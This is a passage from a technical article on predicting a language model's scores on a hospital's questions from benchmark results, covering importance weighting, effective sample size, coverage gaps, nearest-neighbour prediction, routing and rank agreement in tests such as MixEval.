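In *Mandoline*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) set out two conditions for this to work. Every kind of question in the target must also occur in the source. The relation between a question and its correct answer must be the same in both, so that a model's answer to a given question would earn the same score in either one.

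The evaluator also has to estimate the weights, because real questions do not come sorted into two kinds and nearly every embedding is unique. One option is to estimate the density of source items and of target items around each embedding, then divide the target density by the source density. With hundreds of dimensions, the items are so thinly spread that both estimates can be badly wrong, and dividing them can make the errors worse. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell target items from source items. If both sets are the same size and the classifier gives a source item an 80% chance of belonging to the target, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

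Irrelevant differences between the sets can also ruin the weights. If every hospital question begins with a ward number and no benchmark question does, a density model could rate every benchmark question as unlike the hospital's. Mandoline avoids this by having the user write simple yes-or-no tests for differences that matter, such as whether a question involves a drug dose, and weighting the source items only by the results. In experiments on text and images, its estimation error was as little as a third of standard importance weighting's when the tests captured all the relevant differences. The estimate remains biased if the tests miss one, for example if the hospital's dosing questions are harder than those in the benchmarks.

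Importance weighting did poorly in a more recent comparison of ways to predict an image classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*). Over 18 groups of tests, its error averaged 13.8 points, compared with 12.3 for averaging the classifier's own confidence and 6.5 for the best method. Its error ranged from 3.7 to 23.6 points, depending on the test. Some tests used artificially corrupted images, which may have no good counterpart among the clean source images. Language benchmarks may give different results, but the comparison is a reason to check importance weights before trusting them.

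### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it depends mostly on the items with large weights. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally noisy estimate.

Suppose the results on individual items are independent and each has variance σ². If the weights w₁, w₂, … add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + …). The variance of a plain average of n items is σ² / n. The two are equal when n is 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …). For weights that do not add up to 1, the formula is:

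effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives this formula more generally, treating the weights as random instead of fixed.

With 100 algebra questions and 100 proofs in the source pool, the weights in the example add up to 100 × 0.4 + 100 × 1.6 = 200. Their squares add up to 100 × 0.16 + 100 × 2.56 = 272. The effective sample size is 200² / 272, or about 147 out of 200 items.

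The loss is much greater if the pool contains few items of the kind that makes up most of the target. With 190 algebra questions and 10 proofs, each proof would have a weight of 16, and the effective sample size would be about 16. The estimate would depend almost entirely on the 10 proofs.

The same formula works for S1, which also gives unequal weights to source items. An item that is a neighbour of 100 target questions counts 100 times. With five neighbours for each of the hospital's 2,000 questions, there are 10,000 neighbour places. Suppose 50 benchmark items fill 100 places each, and 5,000 others fill one each. The hospital would have retrieved 5,050 different items, but the effective sample size would be 198.

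The effective sample size is only a rough guide. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) points out that the formula leaves out the scores being averaged, which can cause a substantial error, and is unreliable when some weights are extreme. In the algebra example, the effective sample size would still be 147 if the target were 80% algebra and 20% proofs, but the standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 4.0 because this model's results vary less on algebra. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the derivation relies on so many approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable estimate.

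A low figure is therefore a useful warning. A high one is weak reassurance because only source items have weights, so the figure does not reflect target questions with no counterpart in the source pool.

### BIS: importance weighting for code benchmarks

BIS applies importance weighting to programming tasks. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Importance Sampling is All You Need* that BIS predicts a model's average score on a new code benchmark to within about one percentage point, without running the code.

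BIS embeds every task with BERT and trains two density models, one on the source tasks and one on the target tasks. Each is an importance-weighted autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct embeddings and can estimate how likely an embedding is. BIS weights each source task by dividing its likelihood under the target density model by its likelihood under the source density model. It lowers any weight above the 90th percentile to that percentile (clipping), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The prediction is the weighted average of the evaluated model's scores on the source tasks.

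Shi and colleagues tested four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. They merged eight benchmarks into a collection of 992 tasks called Evo and kept the ninth, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks), separate. They then used each collection to predict the models' results on the other. The main test therefore has only eight predictions, for four closely related models on one pair of task collections.

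The average error was 0.8 points when predicting Evo CodeBLEU scores from BigCodeBench and 1.4 points in the other direction, or 1.1 overall. CodeBLEU measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, not whether it works. For the share of tasks the smallest model solved on its first attempt, the errors were 2.2 and 2.1 points.

Such small errors would be impressive if the two collections gave very different scores, but they seem not to. The obvious comparison is with the plain source average, which simply predicts that a model will score the same on the target as on the source. Shi and colleagues do not list it among their comparisons, but their results for linear regression suggest how it would have done:

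| Model | Error in points, BigCodeBench predicting Evo | Error in points, Evo predicting BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| CodeLlama 13B | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −3.4 | +3.4 |
| CodeLlama 70B | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The errors in the two directions are exact opposites, as they would be with the plain average. If a model scores 3.4 points lower on the first collection than on the second, using each score to predict the other gives errors of −3.4 and +3.4. Two other methods in the comparison show the same pattern with almost identical numbers, so the plain average probably had an error of about 1.75 points, and BIS improved on it by only about 0.65.

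Even this gain may be partly due to tuning. Shi and colleagues chose the 90th percentile after comparing five clipping levels on these same predictions. The other four gave average errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points, probably worse than the plain average. Average errors also ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 points depending on how many samples the density models drew. The hospital could not choose the best settings this way, because it would not know the errors on its own questions.

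The weights seem to have had little effect on other measures of the code. For a security score, the errors were −3.7 to −4.0 points in one direction and +4.0 to +4.3 in the other, again close to what the plain average would produce. The choice of density model also mattered a great deal. Replacing the autoencoders with Gaussian mixtures, a standard way of modelling densities, gave errors between 22 and 51 points. With only 100 tasks in each set, BIS's own errors ranged from 5.8 to 17.3 points.

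The experiments show that a weighted average can predict scores closely when two benchmarks contain similar tasks and models do about equally well on both. They do not test the harder case in which the target benchmark is much more difficult than the source. Shi and colleagues leave very different programming languages and settings to future work.

### What the proof of BIS requires

Shi and colleagues also prove that their estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over repeated draws of source tasks. The proof is the derivation of importance weighting above, with an added average over the programs a model might write for each task. The proof is valid under its assumptions, but BIS does not meet all of them in practice.

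The proof assumes that any task that could appear in the target could also appear in the source. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet across domains or programming languages.

It also uses a single scoring function for the source and target benchmarks, although benchmarks can score the same task differently. Suppose 60% of a model's programs pass the source benchmark's tests, but half of those would fail the target benchmark's stricter tests. If the tasks are the same, every weight is 1 and BIS predicts 60%, but the true score is 30%.

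Finally, the proof uses the true weights, while BIS has to estimate them. A second theorem bounds the resulting error, but assumes both density models are already very close to the true densities. Nothing guarantees this accuracy with a few hundred or a few thousand tasks and 768-dimensional embeddings.

Clipping adds a further bias, as the researchers acknowledge. In the algebra example, suppose the evaluator caps all weights at 1. The weight on the proofs falls from 1.6 to 1, and after rescaling the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.54, closer to the plain average of 0.65. The effective sample size also rises, from 147 to 169, which makes the estimate look more reliable even though it is less accurate. Clipping can still be worthwhile when the estimate would otherwise depend mostly on a few extreme weights, but the proof behind the method no longer applies.

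### How much a coverage gap can matter

If part of the target has no counterpart in the source pool, no weighting of the source results can estimate the model's score on that part. Suppose 30% of the hospital's questions concern local procedures that no benchmark covers, and the model's estimated score on the other 70% is 0.50. The covered questions contribute 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35 to the total score, and the uncovered ones contribute between 0 and 0.30, depending on how many the model gets right. The true score could therefore be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, even if the estimate for the covered part is exactly right.

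The usual formulas each give a single number instead of this range. Importance weights rescaled to add up to 1 give an estimate of 0.50, as if the model did as well on the uncovered questions as on the covered ones. The original weights give 0.35, as if it got all the uncovered questions wrong. S1 gives another figure, which includes results on irrelevant neighbours of the uncovered questions.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study the same problem for policies that make decisions, such as which treatment to give a patient. They use records of an old policy to predict how well a new policy would work when the old one never made some of the new one's decisions. They split the new policy's result into a part that the records cover and a part that they don't, then calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the uncovered part. Their simplest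 version assumes only that outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, as in the hospital example.

The range is as wide as the uncovered share of the target, so an uncovered share of 5% would matter much less than one of 30%. Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the uncovered questions have four answer options and the model does at least as well as guessing, it will get at least 25% of them right, which raises the lowest possible score from 0.35 to 0.425.

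Khan and colleagues mainly study a different assumption, that the expected outcome changes gradually with distance. For the hospital, this means the model's chances of success on two questions can differ by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a number the evaluator chooses. Suppose every uncovered question is at a distance of 0.2 from a covered question on which the model has a 50% chance of success. With L = 1, its chance on each uncovered question is between 30% and 70%, and the total score is between 0.44 and 0.56. With L = 2, these ranges widen to 10% to 90% and 0.38 to 0.62.

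The source results cannot show which L is right for the uncovered questions. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on that choice. If the hospital requires a score of 0.60, for instance, it can reject the model when L is 1 but not when L is 2.

They also stress that the evaluator should choose a measure of distance along which outcomes plausibly change gradually. This condition is hard to meet with text embeddings, since a small change in wording can make a question much harder. The method also needs a distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance does not always have this property, but the angle between two embeddings does, so the hospital could use the angle instead.

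The hospital must also decide which questions count as uncovered, for example with the distance check or the relevance filter from the previous section. If it wrongly counts Go questions as covered because they lie close to Python ones, the range will be too narrow. Grading some of the model's answers to the uncovered questions would narrow the range without assuming anything about distance.

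## Does closeness in text predict success or failure?

All the estimates in the previous section assume that a model that succeeds on an item's neighbours will probably succeed on the item. Testing this assumption takes some care because a strong model succeeds on most items, whether they are similar or not.

### What a fair test compares against

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Its results on two randomly chosen questions will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a method predicts each result by copying the nearest neighbour's, and is right 85% of the time, it is only three percentage points better than copying the result of a random question. It is also worse than always predicting success, which is right 90% of the time.

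A high correlation between predicted and actual scores across models can be just as misleading, because some models are stronger than others at nearly everything.

A fair test compares neighbours with simpler predictors that use the same results:

| Neighbours compared with | What it means if neighbours do better |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen source items | Closeness adds something to the model's general strength |
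| The model's average over the whole source pool | The same, without the noise of a small random sample |
| The average on the benchmark that the target item comes from | Neighbours do more than identify the benchmark |
| Items of the same category and difficulty | Closeness is informative beyond subject and difficulty |

The hospital cannot make the third comparison because its questions do not come from a benchmark with known results. Researchers can make it whenever they take their target items from existing benchmarks. The hospital's nearest equivalent would be the model's average on medical exams.

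*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) embedded 48 questions using the internal representations of five language models. One of the five, Pythia, had the same result on a question as on its nearest neighbour for 89.6% of the questions, compared with 50.0% when the results were shuffled.

But Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of the 24 factual questions right. Predicting failure on arithmetic and success on facts, without using neighbours, would have been correct for 45 of the 48 questions, or 93.8%. Among the factual questions alone, neighbours had the same result 83.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% expected by chance. A difference this size could easily be random, but with only three wrong answers, the test was too small to rule out a real effect.

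### Neighbours compared with matched items

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*. They wanted to shrink benchmarks by dropping items that are close to others. This would be harmless if models had the same results on close items, so they checked whether models did.

They used the results of 66 models on four benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics). They linked any two items closer than a threshold distance, kept the largest set of items with no links between them, and paired each dropped item with the nearest kept item.

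For each pair, they compared the items' difficulty, measured as the share of the 66 models that solved each one. They also counted how many models solved both items or failed both.

The most informative comparison used matched pairs. For each original pair, the researchers kept the dropped item but replaced its neighbour with a random item of the same category and difficulty. If closeness mattered beyond category and difficulty, models should have had the same result on both items more often in the original pairs than in the matched ones.

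The table gives averages over six embedding models and three distance measures, with a threshold that linked the closest fifth of all pairs. IFEval has no category labels, so it has no matched items.

| Benchmark | Difficulty correlation, neighbours | Difficulty correlation, random items of the same category | Difficulty correlation, random items | Same result, neighbours | Same result, matched items |
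|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| IFEval | 0.10 | – | −0.01 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Neighbours were only slightly more alike in difficulty than random pairs. A neighbour's difficulty explained between 1% and 4% of the variation in the dropped item's difficulty (the square of their correlation). On MMLU-Pro, a random item from the same subject predicted the dropped item's difficulty almost as well as a neighbour did. No embedding model was consistently best across the four benchmarks.

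The gap between neighbours and items matched on category and difficulty was at most half a point, and it stayed within 1.3 points for every embedding model. An evaluator could therefore replace a neighbour with a matched item with almost no loss.

Retrieval still found items on the same subject without using any labels. On MMLU-Pro, 59% of neighbours were in the same category, compared with 8% of random pairs. On GPQA the figures were 95% and 37%, and on Omni-MATH 60% and 23%. This would help the hospital if nobody has sorted its questions by subject.

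However, copying a model's result from the neighbour would have been wrong for 36 to 42% of the models on an average pair. Kjorvezir and colleagues therefore conclude that closeness captures category and difficulty but not "prompt interchangeability".

Embeddings seem to reflect people's ratings of a question's difficulty better than the share of models that solve it. On Omni-MATH, the official difficulty ratings of neighbouring questions had a correlation of 0.44, about twice the correlation for the share of models that solved each question. On GPQA, the correlation was 0.22 for difficulty ratings by the people who wrote the questions, but only 0.05 for ratings by the people who checked them.

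Kjorvezir and colleagues also looked at all pairs of items, not just neighbours. In 19 of 24 combinations of embedding model and benchmark, models' results were more alike on closer items than the items' difficulties alone would predict. The effect was clearest on MMLU-Pro, where this extra similarity had a correlation with closeness of 0.07 to 0.23. They attribute it to shared categories, which makes sense because the benchmark ranges from law to physics.

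This test was easier than the hospital's task because both items in each pair came from the same benchmark and so had the same scoring rules. But it may have been too strict, because the method drops items that are close to others, so the nearest kept item is not always the nearest item. Near-duplicates might have more similar results than these pairs did. However, with a stricter threshold that linked only the closest tenth of all pairs, the advantage of neighbours over matched items was still only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

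The researchers' attempts to shrink the benchmarks give similar evidence. If close items had similar results, one item from each cluster of close items should estimate a model's full score better than the same number of random items. In one comparison, they divided each benchmark into as many clusters as they wanted items, then kept the item nearest the centre of each. The average error in a model's estimated accuracy was 2.10 points, compared with 1.94 for random subsets of the same size. Weighting each item by the size of its cluster might have helped, but the unweighted result shows no benefit from using closeness.

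### Predicting individual answers

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, compared nearest neighbours with several simple guesses on a more direct task, predicting whether each model answered each test question correctly. Their data covered 112 models and ten benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exams and common-sense reasoning. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the stored ones.

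| Method | Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall majority | The more common outcome in the whole dataset | 63.4% |
| Model majority | The more common outcome for that model | 63.6% |
| Benchmark majority | The more common outcome on that benchmark, across all models | 71.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | Results on the closest questions | 71.5% |
| EmbedLLM | A learned vector for each model, combined with the question's embedding | 74.1% |

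Nearest neighbours beat the overall majority by 8.1 points, but knowing only which benchmark a question came from gave 7.7 of those points. Retrieving specific questions therefore added about 0.4 points.

Even this small advantage may not come from closeness, because the benchmark majority baseline makes the same guess for every model, while nearest neighbours can use differences between models. A fairer baseline would predict each model's more common outcome on each benchmark. If a weak model fails most medical questions and a strong one passes most of them, it would predict failure for the first and success for the second on every medical question. Yao and colleagues do not list this baseline among theirs, but it might well match or beat nearest neighbours.

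The percentage of correct predictions also doesn't reflect whether a method can distinguish a 55% chance of success from a 95% chance. Nearest neighbours might have a clearer advantage on the Brier score.

EmbedLLM beat nearest neighbours by 2.6 points, so plain averaging leaves some information unused. Yao and colleagues' method, also tested on new models and unfamiliar benchmarks, did better still. It gives each model and each question a vector in the same space, where the direction of a question's vector represents its subject and the length represents its difficulty. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would treat two questions with the same direction as identical even if one were much harder.

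### Predicting scores from task descriptions

The two tests above concern single questions. The closest equivalent for whole benchmarks is the test by Park and colleagues, which the first section introduced. It used a collection of 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the results for 2023–2024 resemble those for 2025:

| Method | Mean absolute error, 2023–2024 | Correlation, 2023–2024 | Mean absolute error, 2025 | Correlation, 2025 |
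|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 21.4 | – | 23.0 | – |
| Nearest descriptions | 19.9 | 0.30 | 21.2 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 reading the description | 14.7 | 0.69 | 14.8 | 0.62 |

Predictions from neighbours had 7 to 8% less error than the plain average, and GPT-5's predictions had 31 to 36% less. Even the neighbours' small improvement may be inflated, because many datasets appear more than once in the collection, so a neighbour could describe the same dataset under different test conditions.

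Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning also predicted 20 scores each from the same descriptions. Their error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the average on those tasks. They improved on the average by about as little as the nearest descriptions did, but on a different and much smaller sample.

GPT-5's error in 2025 was about the same on datasets that were new in the paper reporting the score (15.1 points) as on older datasets (14.7), so it probably did not do well just by recalling published results. It may instead have learned roughly how well language models do on different kinds of task. For instance, a description of a ten-way classification task with long legal documents gives a reader clues about difficulty, but those clues have little effect on the distance between embeddings.

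The comparison is fair because it uses only two models, which removes most of the differences in general strength that can make predictions look good. But current models are much stronger than these two, and neighbours may be more or less useful for predicting their results.

### The evidence from routing

Research on routing seems to support nearest neighbours. In Li's ten tests, described in the second section, averaging the results of 100 neighbours scored 52.7, against 51.7 for a neural network and 51.8 for a more elaborate network that represents questions and models as a graph. Only linear methods and a second type of neural network scored higher, reaching at most 53.1.

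In the larger comparison by Lu and colleagues, nearest neighbours always came within 0.35 percentage points of the best method, although many of the other methods took far more effort to train.

Li attributes this success to locality, the idea that models perform similarly on questions with close embeddings. He measured the agreement between pairs of questions, meaning how closely the models' scores on one question correlated with their scores on the other. He then grouped the pairs by embedding distance and compared the groups. Agreement fell as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.815 on a set of science questions and −0.875 on a set of school mathematics problems.

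These figures can be consistent with the weak correlations that Kjorvezir and colleagues found, because they are averages over many pairs, and averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose distance has a correlation of only −0.1 with agreement for single pairs, and so explains 1% of the variation. If each group contains 1,000 independent pairs, averaging reduces the remaining 99% to about 0.1%, and the correlation between group averages is then about −0.95. Li's result shows that close questions are more alike on average, but it could be this strong even if closeness were nearly useless for a single question.

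Routing is also closer to ranking models than to predicting a score, so a router can choose well even if the neighbours lead it to greatly overestimate every model's score. A question that every model gets wrong lowers the scores being predicted but has no effect on the choice between routers.

A router can also do well by recognising the general subject of a question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routing methods in *LLMRouterBench* and found that several of the best had nearly the same accuracy. One of them simply groups questions by their embeddings and picks the best model for each group. The researchers suggest that much of the gain comes from coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from programming.

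To support this, they compared the routers with an ideal rule that picks the single best model for each dataset. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives the average accuracies from that benchmark. The best single model reached 68.0%, the router that groups questions 71.9%, and the ideal rule 73.1%. A perfect router, which picks the best model for each question, would have reached 91.6%. The router that groups questions therefore gained less than it could have by identifying each question's dataset, and it was almost 20 points short of the perfect router.

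The weakness is clearest on questions that few models can answer. In *LLMRouterBench*, at most three of the 20 models correctly answered each of 410 questions, about 12% of the test. The grouping router picked a successful model for only 24.6% of these questions, though this was better than picking at random, which would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

Shihab and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight models and four benchmarks. A perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best real router beat it by only 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5 to 14.4% of the possible gain.

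They also calculated confidence intervals for the best of 11 policies, which included nearest neighbours, two trained routers and the eight policies of always using the same model. On every benchmark, the interval for the gain over the best single model started at zero and extended to between 12 and 21 points. The intervals were this wide because each benchmark had only 200 or 300 questions, so the data do not rule out a large gain. In *RouterEval* (2025), existing routers, including one based on nearest neighbours, did worse than the best single model in most settings.

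### Why neighbours can match trained methods and still predict little

The results on routing and on individual success are compatible if embeddings contain little information about individual success and nearest-neighbour methods already use most of it. Trained methods would then improve little on nearest neighbours.

The previous section's comparison of neighbour averaging with 11 other routers fits this explanation. When only one of two models had answered a question correctly, neighbour averaging gave that model the higher score in 66.5 to 88.7% of cases, depending on the collection. The best of the other routers was never more than 0.6 points ahead.

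Lu and colleagues also found evidence that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. On questions that few models could answer, the routers chose each model about as often as they did across all questions, even though correct answers were spread much more evenly among the models.

The embeddings might have been the problem, so the researchers also tried improving them. They increased the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger embedding model, and trained it together with the router. Eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 percentage points, to 69.4% accuracy, but remained 13.3 points below a perfect router. Nearest neighbours reached the same 69.4% with the larger question set and embedding model, without training the embeddings.

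Random variation in the models' answers explains little of the remaining gap. When Lu and colleagues had each of nine models answer 5,000 questions ten times and took the majority result, the accuracy of a perfect router fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The models therefore differ consistently on individual questions, but the routers could not predict most of these differences from the question text. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt at the question.

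The EmbedLLM method's results suggest that nearest neighbours captures most of the useful information but not all of it. When Yao and colleagues predicted whether answers were correct, EmbedLLM beat nearest neighbours by 2.6 points. When Lu and colleagues used it to choose among the same number of models, on a collection also called EmbedLLM, it was 1.1 points less accurate than nearest neighbours. The difference may come from how each team tuned the methods, or it could mean that a method can learn more about a question's difficulty without getting better at choosing between models.

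The hospital's score depends mostly on how hard its questions are. If they are as hard as benchmark questions on the same subjects, neighbours can estimate the average score well even though they predict individual answers poorly, because errors in both directions cancel out. The model's average benchmark score on each subject might give an equally good estimate.

If the hospital's questions are harder than the benchmark questions, the errors will not cancel out. The correlations from Kjorvezir and colleagues can be used to calculate roughly how large the resulting error would be. When two quantities vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.2, an item 10 points below average on one is expected to be 2 points below average on the other. So if models score 10 points lower on the hospital's questions than on typical questions in the source pool, they would score only about 2 points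 lower on the neighbours than on the pool. The predicted score would be about 8 points too high, and increasing k would reduce the noise but not this error.

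## Do retrieved test sets rank models as the target does?

An error of 8 points that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged. A hospital that only wants to choose between several models could therefore pick the one that scores highest on retrieved items, as long as those items rank the models in the same order as the hospital's questions would. In published tests, retrieved items have sometimes reproduced a target ranking almost perfectly and sometimes reversed it.

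### MixEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *MixEval*, a general test made up of the benchmark questions closest to what people ask online. They wanted it to rank models as Chatbot Arena does. On that website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, a measure of strength borrowed from chess. The researchers estimate that collecting enough votes to rate one model would cost about $2,900 at crowdworkers' rates.

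They built the test in four steps:

1. They trained a language model to find user queries in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found about two million.
2. GPT-4 Turbo removed sentences that were not really queries, as well as queries that needed more than text.
3. An embedding model turned the queries and the questions from 18 benchmarks into vectors.
4. For each query, they took the benchmark question with the highest cosine similarity, along with its reference answer.

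Any text accompanying the chosen question also had to meet a length limit, because many benchmark questions include a passage to read and the researchers wanted to keep long passages from distorting the mixture. In the finished test, the average question is only 23 tokens (words or parts of words), and most have no passage. More than half of the 4,000 questions come from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and MMLU, a set of exam questions.

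Spearman's rho with the Arena ranking was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard, a subset of 1,000 questions. To choose this subset, Ni and colleagues favoured questions that many models got wrong, and gave more weight to mistakes by more accurate models. They also kept the mix of topics close to that of the full test.

### How much the matching contributed

Ordinary benchmarks agreed less well with the Arena. The correlation was 0.78 for GSM8K (school mathematics), 0.50 for MATH (competition mathematics), 0.37 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google searches) and 0.28 for MBPP (short Python programs). For ten benchmarks, Ni and colleagues then kept only the questions that web queries had retrieved. The correlation rose for all ten, and by more than 40% for some, including BoolQ.

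A mixture of benchmarks might agree with the Arena only because it covers more subjects. To check this, the researchers made a second test that drew the same share of questions from each benchmark as MixEval but chose them at random. Its correlation with the Arena was much lower than MixEval's, and barely higher than that of a mixture with equal numbers of questions from every benchmark. A fair test needs this comparison with random questions, and the result suggests that the choice of individual questions mattered.

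Closeness in meaning may not be the reason, however. Random sampling can include long passages that the length limit excluded, so the comparison does not separate the effects of matching and the limit. Overlap in topic also explains little. GSM8K covers a narrow range of topics but has a correlation of 0.78 with the Arena, while BoolQ overlaps heavily with web queries and has a correlation of only 0.37. The easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science questions, cover similar topics but have quite different correlations. Ni and colleagues think difficulty probably matters too, so the matching may have helped partly by picking questions of a more suitable difficulty.

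The researchers retrieved questions to match web queries, whereas the Arena's visitors ask more technical questions and judge the answers by preference, without an answer key. The researchers did not grade the models' answers to the web queries, so the 0.93 correlation with the Arena does not measure how well the retrieved questions stand in for those queries. Agreement between such different tests suggests that both mostly reflect the models' general strength.

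### Queries without a good match

MixEval's search returns a benchmark question for every query, however poor the match. In *LIME*, Zhu, Zang and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach for models that answer questions about images, but added a relevance check. For each of 45,200 real user questions, they retrieved the ten most similar items from LIME, their selection of 9,403 items from ten image benchmarks. The search used the text of the question and a description of the image. A language model then checked whether each pair matched in theme, type of question and content.

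Only about 1,100 relevant items remained, and they clustered in a few categories, such as data analysis, general description and object recognition. Face recognition, problem solving and scene description were missing. Zhu and colleagues did not rank models on the matched items, but such a ranking would mostly reflect the categories that the benchmarks cover.

### A wide spread of strength inflates the correlation

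A high rank correlation can also come from including models that nobody would confuse. In this invented example, the retrieved items reverse the order of the three best models:

| Model | Score on target | Score on retrieved items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 74 |
| B | 80 | 76 |
| C | 78 | 78 |
| D | 65 | 60 |
| E | 55 | 52 |
| F | 45 | 41 |
| G | 35 | 30 |
| H | 25 | 22 |

Spearman's rho is 0.90 over all eight models, but −1 over A, B and C. A hospital would probably consider only those three, and the retrieved items would lead it to choose the worst of them.

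Something similar happens with MixEval, though less severely. Ni and colleagues list scores for 34 models with Arena ratings from 927 to 1287. On the usual Elo scale, the top model should beat the bottom one in about 89% of comparisons, so almost any test would rank those two correctly. Among the ten highest-rated models, rho falls to 0.66 for MixEval but stays at 0.92 for MixEval-Hard.

Among the five highest-rated models, rho is −0.1 for MixEval and 0.6 for MixEval-Hard. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, and three of them had ratings within 10 points of each other, so their order in the Arena was uncertain. But many buyers are choosing among the top models, and the overall figure of 0.93 is little help to them.

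### A ceiling hides differences

MixEval had trouble separating the best models partly because they answered most of its questions correctly. The three highest scores were 88.8, 88.1 and 87.9. With 4,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. These models were available by May 2024. Many later models are much stronger and would probably be even harder to tell apart on the same questions. The top score on MixEval-Hard was 64.7, which left more room for strong models to score differently.

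Retrieved items can have this problem even when the target does not, because they may be much easier. Suppose two models would score 70% and 60% on the hospital's questions, but 98% and 97% on the retrieved items. With 200 questions and independent results, the 10-point difference on the hospital's questions has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the better model would usually score higher. The 1-point difference on the retrieved items has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance could easily reverse the order.

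An evaluator can check a test set for a ceiling before using it by comparing the best model's score with the median model's. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They excluded four benchmarks, including BoolQ, where the gap was less than 5% of the possible range.

Another remedy is to drop the items that nearly every model answers correctly. The hospital can do this without new tests because it already has the results on the source items. Zhu and colleagues built LIME with this filter and others. On the original benchmarks, three versions of the image model LLaVA-1.6, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, scored 64.8, 67.3 and 67.2. On LIME they scored 30.2, 37.1 and 44.1. The filtered set separates the models better, but it is unsuitable for predicting a score because it is deliberately harder than the benchmarks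 it came from.

### Rankings for specific uses

Diddee and colleagues used BenchBrowser to test something closer to the hospital's problem. For uses that already have a dedicated test, such as answering questions for biomedical research, they compared how eight models ranked on that test and on the retrieved items. All eight were fairly small, with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, so differences in general strength could explain less of any agreement between the rankings than in MixEval.

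A small set of items ranks models unreliably even if every item is perfectly relevant. To allow for this, the researchers calculated two averages of Kendall's tau for each use, over 50 random draws:

- **Dedicated test against itself:** They drew as many questions from the dedicated test as BenchBrowser had retrieved, and compared the ranking on this sample with the ranking on the full test.
- **Retrieved items against the dedicated test:** They compared the ranking on the retrieved items with the ranking on a sample of the same size from the dedicated test.

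They subtracted the second figure from the first. Suppose that samples of 20 questions have an average tau of 0.7 with the full dedicated test. If 20 retrieved items have a tau of 0.6, the difference is 0.1, and most of the disagreement comes from having so few questions. If the retrieved items have a tau of −0.1, the difference is 0.8, which the small sample size cannot explain.

The subtraction is slightly biased against the retrieved items, because their figure compares two small samples, while the other figure compares a small sample with the full test. Diddee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of small samples from the dedicated test. For most uses, these samples agreed with each other almost as well as they did with the full test, so the bias is probably minor.

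The results varied sharply between uses, even though the researchers included only uses whose retrieved items people had rated, on average, at least partly relevant. For some uses, the retrieved items ranked the models about as well as a sample of the dedicated test did. Often, though, tau was much lower, and for some uses it was close to zero or negative.

The scoring method may have exaggerated the disagreement. Diddee and colleagues wrote five descriptions of each use, retrieved a set of items for each description, and scored each model on the set where it did best. Two models could therefore have been scored on different questions, which can change their order for reasons unrelated to the use.

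Agreement was better in another of their experiments, which covered 58 school, university and reasoning subjects. Results on the retrieved items correlated fairly strongly with results on the dedicated tests. But the database contained only the tests for those 58 subjects, so the search could return questions from the same test it was meant to match. All the questions also had similar scoring rules, based on accuracy or exact answers.

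### Three causes of reversed rankings

Diddee and colleagues read the retrieved items to find out why some rankings reversed and identified three recurring causes. They did not measure how much each contributed.

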